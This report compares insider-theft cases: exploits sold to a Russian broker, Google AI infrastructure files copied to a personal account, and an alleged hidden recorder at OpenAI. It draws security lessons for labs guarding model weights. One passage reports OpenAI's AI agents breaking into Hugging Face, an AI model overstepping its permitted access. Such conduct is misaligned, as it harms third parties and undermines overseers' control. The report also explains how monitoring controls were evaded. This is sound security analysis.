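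Breaking into a modern phone usually takes a sequence of exploits. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes a leaked iPhone toolkit that works this way. When the victim opens a web page, the first exploit makes the browser run the attacker's code. Others break out of the sandbox, which confines the browser, and take control of the operating system. The toolkit's 23 exploits made up five complete sequences for different versions of Apple's software. Trenchant sold single components as well as finished tools, so a thief could sell one component without the rest of the sequence.

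Trenchant's customers were the US government and a few allies. The National Security Agency builds its own exploits but is reluctant to lend them to agencies that might expose them in a routine case, and many smaller agencies lack the skills to build any. Uren (2025) concludes in *Peter Williams, Ex-ASD, Pleads Guilty to Selling Eight Exploits to Russia* that governments need private suppliers, even though suppliers sometimes leak.

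### Contracts signed "John Taylor"

Williams had worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, his country's equivalent of the National Security Agency. His team there examined security products before the government used them on classified networks. By 2016 he had joined one of the firms that became Trenchant.

In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, he opened an anonymous email account under the name John Taylor and wrote to Operation Zero, a St. Petersburg company that buys exploits and resells them to customers outside NATO. The company advertises the Russian government as one of its customers. Prosecutors said he chose it because it paid the most.

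The first contract was for about $240,000 in cryptocurrency. *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (Zetter, 2025) describes how the deals worked, based on a statement of facts filed with the court. The broker tested the code before paying, and paid more if it kept working. Williams also promised updates in case the software's maker fixed the flaw, and in one contract he agreed to at least three months of support at $10,000 a month. In September 2023 Operation Zero announced that it would pay between $200,000 and $20 million for some phone exploits. That December Williams signed a contract worth $2 million. Across all his contracts he was promised more than $4 million, of which he received about $1.3 million.

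Trenchant stored its code on an air-gapped network, which had no connection to the internet. Williams copied files from it to a portable drive at the company's offices in Washington and Sydney. He then moved them to his own computer, deleted details that pointed to him or Trenchant, and sent the encrypted files to the broker.

### The thief oversees the inquiry

In October 2024, two and a half years after the first sale, the FBI told Trenchant that a foreign broker had some of its code. According to Lorenzo Franceschi-Bicchierai's TechCrunch article *Inside the story of the US defense contractor who leaked hacking tools* (2026), Trenchant confirmed this by matching company-specific data in a component that was on sale.

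That same month Williams became Trenchant's general manager. The company had him oversee the investigator it assigned to the leak. The inquiry found no compromise of the secure network, except that a former employee had once gone online from an air-gapped device. The finding was correct in that no outsider had broken in.

In February 2025 Trenchant called one of its developers to the London office for what he thought was a team-building exercise. There, Williams told him by video call that the company suspected him of working for a second employer. Trenchant suspended him, took his devices and later fired him. Colleagues told him that the company actually suspected him of stealing exploits for Google's Chrome browser. He denied it and said he worked only on iPhones and had no access to Chrome exploits.

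Prosecutors said that Williams "stood idly by" while the company essentially blamed the developer for what Williams had done. Williams's lawyer replied that the company had dismissed the developer for misconduct, including holding a second job and handling the company's intellectual property carelessly. Both statements could be true. The court documents don't establish whether Williams steered suspicion toward the developer, but Williams was in a position to do so, which was enough to make the inquiry worthless as a check on him.

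At some point Williams recognized code he had sold to Operation Zero in use by a South Korean broker, but he still sold the Russians at least one more tool. In June 2025 he signed a $500,000 contract and delivered the code days before a meeting with the FBI. On 2 July he told the agents he thought someone with access to the secure network had probably copied the stolen files to a phone or an external drive.

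He met the agents again on 6 August. About an hour into the interview, they showed him his contracts, the receipts for his cryptocurrency payments and evidence of his anonymous email accounts. He confessed, and Trenchant fired him the same day. Zetter does not report how the FBI connected John Taylor with Williams, so it is hard to tell whether Trenchant's own records helped.

### Motive, sentence and sanctions

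Williams told the court that he had suffered from depression and anxiety since early 2020 and was burned out when he began to steal. His wife wrote that he had ignored her advice to cut back on work. His brother wrote that Williams was under heavy financial pressure as the family's only earner. His lawyer said the luxury purchases were an attempt to make up for his long absences from home.

Prosecutors answered that Williams had earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant between 2022 and 2025. During those years he spent about $1.3 million on vacations, cars, jewelry, the down payment on a $1.5 million house and other things. His claim of money troubles is hard to accept, unless the spending caused them. He may well have been depressed, but he acknowledged that depression had not caused his crimes.

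He pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of theft of trade secrets, not to economic espionage. His lawyer argued that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the tools would reach the Russian government, and that they would have brought more serious charges if they had believed he did. The lawyer also pointed out that the tools were not classified and described them as commercial products that Trenchant could have sold to anyone without government permission. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, Trenchant meant to sell them only to the US government and select allies. Judge Loren AliKhan held that stealing from such a company "necessarily implicates national security," and on 24 February 2026 she sentenced him to 87 months in prison. Prosecutors had asked for nine years.

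Williams admitted that he had cost his employer $35 million. The figure matches an estimate he gave the FBI for just two of the eight tools. Trenchant and L3Harris described their losses to the court in sealed documents, so outsiders can't check the figure. Prosecutors wanted him to repay the full $35 million, but in May 2026 the judge ordered him to pay the two companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed under his plea agreement. She canceled the hearing on repayment before ruling (Zetter, *Trenchant Exec Who Sold Zero Days to Russian Buyer Ordered to Pay*). The $35 million is best read as a rough upper estimate of lost sales.

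On the day of the sentencing, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associates. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) relied partly on the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a law against foreigners who knowingly profit from the theft of American trade secrets. This was the first use of that law, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). The sanctions freeze the targets' property in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them, but they cannot recover the stolen tools. The Treasury said that Operation Zero had already resold the tools to at least one unauthorized user, whom it did not name.

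### The trusted administrator

Williams had "super user" access to Trenchant's secure network, so he could see all of its tools, activity and logs, and copy any tool. He was also well placed to know what the company's monitoring would notice. Computer systems need administrators with full access to set permissions, repair faults and read the logs, but security specialists worry about them because the controls on everyone else depend on them.

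The usual protections did little to stop Williams. He had worked for years in a trusted role at an intelligence agency, and had been with Trenchant or its predecessor for about six years before the first sale, so vetting at hire could hardly have predicted it. Checks on his finances might not have helped much either, because someone who earns $775,000 a year can buy a Porsche without raising suspicion. The air gap protected against outside hackers, but Williams worked inside the building.

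Trenchant was also a small, specialized business. A small staff can leave one person with too many jobs, even though having fewer suspects should make a leak easier to trace. By late 2024 Williams was running the company, had full access to its secrets and was overseeing the search for the thief. Nick Leeson's double role at Barings had given him a similar advantage.

Uren expected governments to respond by asking for more robust personnel security, but noted that a defense contractor like L3Harris would already have fairly strict procedures. Tighter screening might catch some people, but limiting what one person could do was the more direct remedy in this case. A general manager has no obvious need to open every exploit his company owns. L3Harris could have kept a copy of Trenchant's logs where nobody at Trenchant could read or change it, and it could have blocked portable drives or required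 a second person's consent before any file left the network. It could also have sent its own investigators when the FBI called. They would have worked more slowly without Williams, who knew the network best, but they could have questioned him as a witness.

AI labs also have administrators who maintain the servers that hold a frontier model's weights. These engineers may be able to read the whole file even if researchers can't, so limiting only researchers' access could leave the people best able to copy the weights unrestricted.

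### How far exploits resemble model weights

Williams's tools fit on a portable drive, and so would the weights of a trillion-parameter model. The tools and the weights are also finished products, unlike Goldman's code or Genentech's documents. Operation Zero only had to run an exploit to see whether it was worth the money, and someone with the software and chips to run stolen weights could test them almost as quickly.

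Either can do harm far beyond the owner's lost sales. Prosecutors said Williams's tools could have given a buyer access to millions of devices. The iPhone toolkit that Google studied is an example of how such tools spread. A customer of a surveillance company was using parts of it in early 2025, and a suspected Russian espionage group used it against visitors to Ukrainian websites that summer. By the end of the year, criminals operating from China were using it to steal cryptocurrency.

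Two former L3Harris employees said that Trenchant had built at least part of this toolkit, according to *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence* (Franceschi-Bicchierai, 2026). The security writer Bruce Schneier inferred in *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026) that a Trenchant employee had sold it to Russia. That is plausible but unproven, since Google called the route unclear and the toolkit could have leaked from a legitimate customer instead.

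Williams also left the originals in place, and Trenchant learned of the theft only because the code turned up for sale. A government that bought a lab's stolen weights would probably keep them to itself, so the lab might never get the same warning.

The biggest difference from stolen model weights is that the software's maker can disable a stolen exploit by repairing the flaw, on devices that install the update. This takes time. In 2025 attackers were still using an exploit for a browser flaw that Apple had fixed in January 2024, and it worked on phones whose owners had not updated them. L3Harris could have limited the damage by telling the software makers which flaws the stolen tools used, though this would have made its own copies useless too. Franceschi-Bicchierai asked Apple, Google and L3Harris whether anyone had done this, and none replied. An AI lab could not disable a stolen copy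 of its weights, which would lose value only as better models appeared.

Williams also stayed in contact with his buyer, Operation Zero, because the flaws his tools exploited could be fixed and it was willing to pay for updates. Each new contract and payment left more evidence for the FBI to find. A thief who sold model weights could deliver them once and have no further contact with the buyer.

An exploit needs very little computing power, so a criminal with a laptop and a web server can use one. A frontier model runs on expensive specialized chips, and serving many users at once takes many of them. Stolen weights therefore have fewer potential buyers, though these still include governments and large companies that already own such chips.

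## Google, 2022–2023: an engineer copies AI infrastructure files

Between May 2022 and May 2023, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied documents to a personal account while arranging a second career in China. The documents described the chips, machines and software in the data centers where Google trains AI models. Nobody could have used them without a great deal of further work, whereas Williams's Russian buyer could test a stolen exploit as soon as it arrived. Google did not discover the copying until December 2023. A jury convicted Ding on 14 counts in January 2026, but the judge has since thrown out seven of them, and both sides are appealing.

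### A second career in China

Ding moved from China to California for a master's degree and worked for two chip companies before joining Google in 2019. He wrote software that helps graphics chips run machine-learning tasks efficiently, so his job gave him legitimate access to a lot of confidential material.

From 2020 he was in touch with a recruiter in China, who introduced him to six companies with little success. The Wire China, a magazine that covers Chinese business, published the fullest account of the trial and quoted some of the companies' feedback. One thought he had too little experience with graphics chips. Another worried that people used to Google's self-built systems might not adapt well elsewhere, which suggests that some of a Google engineer's knowledge is worth less outside Google.

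In May 2022 Ding had a video call with the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology, a start-up that needed a chief technology officer. His first upload, on 21 May, contained 129 documents. In June Rongshu offered him the job at 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), plus a bonus and shares. He never told Google about the offer, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025).

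That August the chairman asked him to tell Rongshu's staff about Google's internal library and whether any of it was confidential. Ding answered that the documents were confidential, but "knowledge is not" once a person has left the job. He was roughly right about the law, which lets people keep using skills they acquired lawfully, but he had already uploaded nearly 600 documents.

He spent the following winter in China, still employed by Google, and pitched Rongshu to investors. None invested, and one wanted more technical detail. Prosecutors told the jury that Ding responded to such requests by uploading more Google documents, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026).

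He left Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, which planned to sell software for linking thousands of chips into one computer. To win a place at MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up incubator, he named a Google vice president he had never met as a reference. Prosecutors said he set up an email account in the man's name and answered the incubator himself. On 24 November he told investors in Beijing that he was one of fewer than ten people in the world who could build a computing platform of that size.

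### What he took and what he left

News reports give very different figures for what Ding took because they count different things. The first indictment referred to more than 500 files. By the trial, the government's total was 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed only 105 of those documents, or 2,425 pages, as trade secrets. The Justice Department described the verdict as covering "more than two thousand pages," which is the safest figure for the theft itself.

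The indictment sorts the secrets into seven categories. Three concern the tensor processing unit (TPU), a chip that Google designed for AI. Two concern machines and software built around graphics chips that Google buys from another company. The last two concern a network card that moves data quickly between computers.

A large model does not fit on one chip, so engineers split the training across thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. If the connections or the scheduling software are slow, expensive chips stand idle. Prosecutors said the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process," which had taken Google more than ten years.

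None of the seven categories covers model weights or the design of any AI model. As with stolen source code, a company with all of Ding's files would still have needed chips and a training run. In early 2023, Rongshu planned to buy Nvidia chips, so the files on Google's own chip would probably have been less useful to it than those on linking graphics chips together. A defense expert witness found it "very implausible" that anyone could rebuild the system, or even parts of it, from the 105 documents. He may well have been right, but a competitor can still save time by reading how Google solved a problem.

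### Why Google's software missed him

Google had more controls than most companies. It had guards, cameras and badge readers at its buildings, and it limited network access for employees who traveled to certain countries, including China. It logged what people did on its network, and automated tools and human analysts searched the logs for signs of trouble.

Google also used data-loss-prevention software, which checks information leaving a company's network against a set of rules. The rules can be based on where the data is going, how much there is, or whether a file has a confidentiality label or comes from a sensitive folder. Depending on its settings, the software records the transfer, blocks it or alerts the security team.

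Rules that look for labels are much better at catching careless employees, who send the original file with its labels intact, than people who copy the contents into a new document. A member of Google's security team testified that Ding's method of copying removed information the software relied on, such as the author's identity and the original folder.

The volume of data was the other difficulty. Google's software for tracking uploads and downloads records about six million events a day. If it raised an alert for one event in 10,000, analysts would have 600 alerts to review every day. Ding's 1,255 documents, counted as one event each, made up about one in 1.7 million of a year's events.

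Even without recognizing each document, a rule that added up each person's transfers to private accounts might have flagged an engineer who uploaded 129 documents in one day, although it would also have flagged innocent people. Goldman Sachs had tried to solve a similar problem by blocking websites where programmers store code. A similar block would have been awkward for Google because Ding used Google's own storage service.

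### An interview at one in the morning

Google eventually noticed one of Ding's uploads. On 2 December 2023, while in China again, he sent 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he planned to leave and recruit colleagues.

An investigator interviewed Ding by video at 9 a.m. California time on 8 December, which was 1 a.m. in China. The investigator later testified that the room was very dark and that Ding did not seem to be in the office. Ding said he had saved the files as evidence of his work and was not looking for another job. He signed a statement falsely claiming that he had deleted all the confidential material he held, and the investigator closed the case. Google already had the logs of the earlier uploads, but nobody searched them. Société Générale's staff had made the same mistake when they accepted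 Kerviel's explanation for each suspicious trade without investigating further.

Google also had a control that should have shown where Ding was. It alerts the security team when an employee logs in from one place and his badge opens a door in another. Ding had asked an intern to scan his badge while he was away, and she did so on 4, 6 and 8 December. The scans made him look present to anyone checking attendance, but they also created the mismatch that the control is designed to detect, and Google failed to act on it. The intern testified that colleagues often scanned each other's badges after the company began requiring people to come to the office. If so, such scans may have been too common for anyone to take seriously.

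Ding resigned on 26 December. Around 29 December, someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google cut off his access within an hour, searched his network history and found the uploads from 2022 and 2023. The next morning he entered the campus on a guest badge and deleted thousands of files from his laptop, but the FBI later found the copies in his personal account. Agents searched his home on 6 January 2024, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

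Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Department official who tracks such cases, called Google's work on insider threats "horrific." That seems too harsh for the software, whose task was hard, but fair for the December interview, when the company already had a suspect, a false story and a complete record of the suspect's actions.

### Fourteen counts and the defense

Prosecutors charged Ding in March 2024 with four counts of trade secret theft. A new indictment in February 2025 charged him with seven, one for each category of secrets, and added seven counts of economic espionage, which requires intending to benefit a foreign government or knowing that the theft will do so. The evidence for the new counts included Zhisuan's plans to sell to state-controlled bodies. Ding had also applied to a Chinese government program that pays people to bring expertise from abroad. In his application, he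 promised to help China reach "the international level" in computing infrastructure.

The engineer's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. They said that more than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, that some had no confidentiality notice, and that others, including a page with a cartoon on it, had a notice they did not need. They also said that some of the technology was already in Google's patents. One lawyer compared the documents to a single piece of a complex puzzle and said that the real value lay in the billions of dollars Google had spent on its data centers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026).

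The argument about access was the strongest of these. Prosecutors alleged that Google restricted the secrets to employees whose duties related to them, which is hard to reconcile with 160,000 people having access. But wide access among staff does not by itself end trade secret protection. The patents could not have covered everything in the 105 documents, because Ding would then have had no reason to copy them.

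The defense also said that he had taken the notes for his own use and never used, sold or passed on the secrets. Prosecutors presented no evidence that he forwarded the files to anyone or opened them after the upload, but copying a secret intending to profit from it is enough for the theft counts. On 29 January 2026, after about three hours of deliberation, the jury found him guilty on all 14 counts.

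### Half the verdict falls

The FBI had called Ding's conviction the first on AI-related economic espionage charges. On 15 June Judge Vince Chhabria rejected a claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. Two weeks later he refused to overturn the theft convictions, citing "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026). But on 20 August, less than seven months after the conviction, he acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts.

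The charges covered uploads that ended in spring 2023, but the evidence about Chinese state bodies came mainly from that autumn. Judge Chhabria had said at a June hearing that he could hardly infer what Ding intended in April from what he did months later. Prosecutors replied that Ding had planned from the start to work with the Chinese government. They pointed out that he had downloaded the files to his own laptop in December 2023, by which time he was courting state-owned companies. Chhabria answered that they had never told the jury the download was itself a theft.

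Prosecutors in the Boeing case had avoided a similar difficulty by charging Chung with possessing stolen documents. The Ding indictment also mentioned possession, but every count covered only the period before 18 April 2023. If the counts had extended to December, prosecutors could have connected his application to the talent program with files he still held.

Atkins's (2026) *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft* reported that prosecutors then asked for nearly six years in prison on the theft counts. The defense asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September Chhabria called the theft a "systematic, brazen effort" and sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, followed by two years of supervised release. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* reported that he must also pay about $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller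 (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, gave the fine as $2,500. Zhisuan has closed, and Ding may have to leave the United States.

The Justice Department is appealing the acquittal, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, MiraclePlus and three companies linked to the incubator, under the law it had first used against the buyer of Williams's exploits. MiraclePlus denies investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case*, but the indictment describes a November 2023 agreement that gave a MiraclePlus affiliate 7% of the company in return for capital. Zhisuan has already closed, so the sanctions will mainly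 affect investors who back similar companies.

### Motive, buyer and means

| | Motive | Recipient | Means | Prison sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu Xue, GSK | A stake in a start-up | Her partners in China | Email and a thumb drive | 8 months |
| Greg Chung, Boeing | Loyalty to China | Chinese aviation officials | Paper taken home | 15 years 8 months |
| Peter Williams, Trenchant | Money | A Russian broker | Portable drive | 87 months |
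| Linwei Ding, Google | His own company | No proven transfer | Personal cloud account | 1 year less a day |

Ding most resembles Xue. Both wanted to use an American employer's research to build a company in China, and prosecutors did not convince a judge in either case that the theft had served anyone else. Williams had a paying customer, and Chung was answering officials' requests, while Ding needed to convince investors that he knew how Google worked.

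A defense case provides clearer evidence of a wish to help a foreign state. Gong, an engineer at a military supplier, also applied for Chinese talent-program money. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, he wrote in his applications that the electronics he proposed to develop had uses in radar and missile navigation. He received nearly four years in prison for stealing trade secrets. Ding wrote nothing comparable about weapons in the published extracts of his application.

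Google is a frontier AI developer, but Ding's theft could have happened at any large chip designer or cloud-computing company. He did not work on models, so his case is weak evidence about how easily someone could steal weights. It is better evidence about the theft of methods and designs that labs keep in ordinary documents, since Google, even with its resources, recorded the copying for a year without recognizing it.

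The case also matters for labs that do not own their data centers. Google rents its chips to other AI companies, including Anthropic, which train their models on them. These companies depend on machines that engineers like Ding work on, but they do not hire those engineers and cannot monitor what they copy.

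## OpenAI, 2026: a hidden recorder and three dismissals

Ding's uploads left entries in Google's logs, though nobody read them for a year. Prosecutors allege that Abdulrahman Alfozan, an engineer at OpenAI, used a hidden recorder to capture what executives said in a meeting room, which a network log would not show. OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September 2026, and Alfozan has pleaded not guilty to eavesdropping. On 1 October the company confirmed that it had dismissed three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. OpenAI has not publicly accused them of any crime, and Korbak says that talking to outside safety evaluators was his job.

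### A recorder behind the television

Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen with permanent US residence, had worked at Meta, according to Combs's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). He joined OpenAI in July 2025. The recorder was hidden in toilet paper and plugged into a USB port on the back of a television. Executives often used the room to discuss unpublished research, product plans and dealings with governments, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI concluded that someone had installed the device around 28 September. The company called it "sophisticated," but Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, a Romanian summary of Financial Times reporting, describes it as rudimentary. The summary also says staff found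 it during a routine check.

The room had no camera, but footage from elsewhere in the building showed Alfozan near the room about six times in September, although he was not authorized to use it, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI then installed a camera, which recorded him entering and checking behind the television. According to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026), footage from 5 October shows him planting a device. OpenAI had already found the first recorder by then, so he may have been looking for it or trying to install another. That day he left a bag elsewhere in the office, and security staff found his wallet, his ID and a second recorder inside, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it found a 'sophisticated recording device' hidden in its offices* (2026).

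The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI fired him the same day. The company had waited nine days after finding the recorder, and some of the clearest evidence in the case came from that period. Genentech took a much larger risk when it kept Xanthe Lam on for six months.

Questions that Alfozan allegedly typed into AI tools provided more evidence. According to the complaint, he used a workplace tool to ask about OpenAI's meeting rooms, their capacities and their calendars. Investigators also found a chatbot account linked to his wife, with prompts about how to "build a continuous audio recorder" and encrypt its memory card. Labs have good reason to keep such questions because they can show what a person was trying to find out, while file logs show only what he opened.

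OpenAI said on 13 October that it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data. This was the company's own early finding, and it did not cover what he might have learned by listening.

### What prosecutors say he recorded

At a hearing on 24 November, prosecutors said that investigators had found 540 recordings on one of Alfozan's devices and that dozens of them captured meetings at OpenAI, according to The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ*. Prosecutors have not said publicly what most of the others contain. A court filing from the day before alleges that Alfozan sorted the files by date, renamed them by subject and made AI transcripts of some. He also appears to have uploaded some to Dropbox, according to The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets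 on hidden bug, US says* (2026). His phone held a photograph of a confidential document on a "strategic partnership" with another company. At least one recording captured a meeting between OpenAI and representatives of a foreign government.

According to the filing, the recordings date from throughout September. If so, a recorder installed behind the television around 28 September could not have made them all during that one placement. Either Alfozan had installed and removed it before, which would fit his repeated visits, or he had used another device. A recorder that stores sound on a memory card is hard to detect on a network, but someone has to return to collect it.

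Prosecutors also describe extensive Saudi contacts. Metz and Mekelburg reported in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that a member of the Saudi royal family had been trying to recruit Alfozan for an AI initiative in the kingdom. Alfozan was also in touch with the Saudi communications ministry, whose minister attended a discussion he hosted in San Francisco in September. He allegedly asked Codex, an OpenAI software agent, for details of OpenAI's meetings with the ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund.

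The contacts alone prove little. Alfozan was OpenAI's only Saudi employee and the Saudi press had praised him as a technology pioneer, so officials had ordinary reasons to know him. The questions about the ministry's meetings are more suspicious, because he allegedly asked them while secretly recording other meetings. But prosecutors have not publicly shown that anyone else received a recording, and the original complaint did not say what he wanted the recordings for.

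His lawyers deny that he stole secrets for Saudi Arabia. They say he has "no special or covert ties" to its government and gave investigators access to his phone, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer. Curiosity might explain why he built a recorder, but if prosecutors have described the files accurately, it is a weaker explanation for recordings of dozens of meetings, sorted by subject.

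### One count of eavesdropping

The only charge is using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries a maximum sentence of five years. Prosecutors don't have to prove that the conversations contained trade secrets or that Alfozan intended anyone to profit from them, though they would have to for theft under section 1832.

The week before the hearing, prosecutors said they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. His lawyers cited that admission when they asked for his release, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026), a blog post based on CNBC's reporting. Prosecutors then wrote on 23 November that many of the recorded discussions might involve trade secrets, and told the court the next day that he had "trade-secret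 material on his computer." These later claims don't contradict the admission, because he could have had the material without stealing it for someone's benefit, but prosecutors were plainly trying to make the case look more serious.

Magistrate Judge Alex Tse had refused bail on 19 October. When the FBI arrested Alfozan, he, his wife and their baby had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. The Saudi consulate had offered to pay his whole bond. Tse compared that offer to a "blank check" and doubted that Alfozan would be risking any of his own money. The defense said that immigration rules required his wife to leave by 12 October, that he was about to start parental leave and that he expected to become a US citizen soon.

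In November Judge Vince Chhabria, who had acquitted Ding of economic espionage, expressed concern about holding Alfozan without evidence of a more serious crime. Tse released him after the hearing on 24 November, saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Alfozan had to put up $500,000 of the $1 million bond, and three friends guaranteed the rest. He must wear an ankle monitor, obey a curfew and stay in the Northern District of California. The next day, prosecutors asked the court to revoke his release, and arguments were scheduled for 3 December. His lawyer says he is complying with the terms of his release, according to Focal News' *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ* (2026). The trial is set for 20 January 2027, but the defense plans to seek a delay.

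### Three researchers and an outside evaluator

OpenAI said on 1 October that Wang, Korbak and Balesni had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures." It also said its investigation had found a pattern of misconduct, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that they had allegedly passed confidential information to an outside AI-safety organization. Korbak worked on OpenAI's safety team, while Wang and Balesni worked on alignment, which aims to make models behave as people intend, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*.

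The dismissals followed an investigation in which OpenAI gave outsiders access. In July its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then let staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, work in its offices for six days, along with a researcher from Redwood Research, another safety organization. Korbak was their main technical contact.

Korbak says OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. He believes the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni says OpenAI told him he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang wrote that the dismissals would make other employees afraid to raise concerns, according to The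 Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). On 8 October the three published a letter asking OpenAI to honor its promise to embed outside evaluators, keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring and state clearly how employees may work with outside safety groups.

OpenAI replied the next day that it had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter." Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'* reports that the company also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, agreed on the need to keep models monitorable, and would go ahead with outside evaluators. In its reply, OpenAI did not accuse the researchers of seeking money or helping a competitor.

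OpenAI has not disclosed what information the researchers allegedly shared, who received it or what the further breach was. An employer can't easily describe a leak without repeating part of it, and it has legal reasons to keep personnel matters private. The researchers may also be bound by confidentiality, which would stop them from publishing the messages that could settle the dispute. The terms of METR's access to OpenAI would also help settle it, since OpenAI had asked Korbak to give METR information and the dispute may be about how much.

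The commentator thezvi wrote in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers because of OpenAI's record. In April 2024 the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner has since said that the supposed leak was a safety planning document he sent to three outside researchers for comment, and that the real reason for his firing was a memo to the board about weak protection against foreign theft. That history is a reason to ask OpenAI for evidence, but it does not show what happened in 2026. Thezvi accepted that the company's statement could describe anything from a pretext to a serious breach.

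### Four ways to report wrongdoing

Alfozan's alleged conduct is easy to classify because he recorded meetings he did not attend and his lawyers do not claim he was exposing wrongdoing. The researchers' case is harder because sending confidential information to a safety evaluator may harm a company's interests while helping the public, and a company investigating its own critic is a poor judge of which matters more. US law addresses this by naming people to whom an employee may safely disclose certain secrets, and the main channels differ by sector.

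| Sector | Main recipient | What a report must concern | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Possible breaches of securities law | 10–30% of the money collected, if penalties exceed $1 million |
| Drugs | A federal court, through a sealed lawsuit under the False Claims Act | Fraud on the government, including its health programs | Usually 15–30% of the money recovered |
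| Defense contracting | Inspectors general and Congress, among others | Lawbreaking, gross waste or danger to the public, connected with a contract | None, unless the employee also brings a False Claims Act suit |
| AI in California | The state attorney general, federal authorities or managers at the company | Danger from a catastrophic risk, or breaches of the state's AI safety law | None |

The SEC's rules also forbid employers to use confidentiality agreements to keep people from contacting the agency. The SEC penalized Two Sigma in January 2025 partly for making departing employees declare that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers asked the SEC in 2024 to investigate the company's agreements on similar grounds. But the SEC enforces securities law, and a company can build a dangerous model without misleading investors.

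The False Claims Act works well against drug companies because public health programs buy so many drugs. GSK paid $750 million in 2010 over faulty medicines from a factory in Puerto Rico. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager who had lost her job after reporting the problems internally, received about $96 million. She and Yu Xue both disclosed GSK's confidential manufacturing information, but Eckard gave it to the government as evidence of defects, while Xue gave it to her business partners, who could use the methods.

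Defense contractors' staff can go to the Pentagon's inspector general, who investigates complaints about reprisals. The law does not let them give classified information to anyone not authorized to receive it, so it would not protect Ian Brinksman's alleged leak to a publisher, whatever his reasons.

A good motive does not excuse unlimited copying either, since anyone who stole documents could then claim to have been collecting evidence. Mary Cafasso, who worked for a unit of the defense contractor General Dynamics, copied tens of thousands of pages before leaving and then brought a False Claims Act suit. In 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California upheld a ruling that she had broken her confidentiality agreement, because she took so much material with no clear connection to the alleged fraud.

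### California's law and the missing recipient

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, provides whistleblower protections designed for frontier AI labs. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report violations of SB 53, or that a developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a catastrophic risk, broadly one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and publish how they protect unreleased model weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders. Other staff, including most engineers, depend mainly on an older state law that protects people who report suspected lawbreaking.

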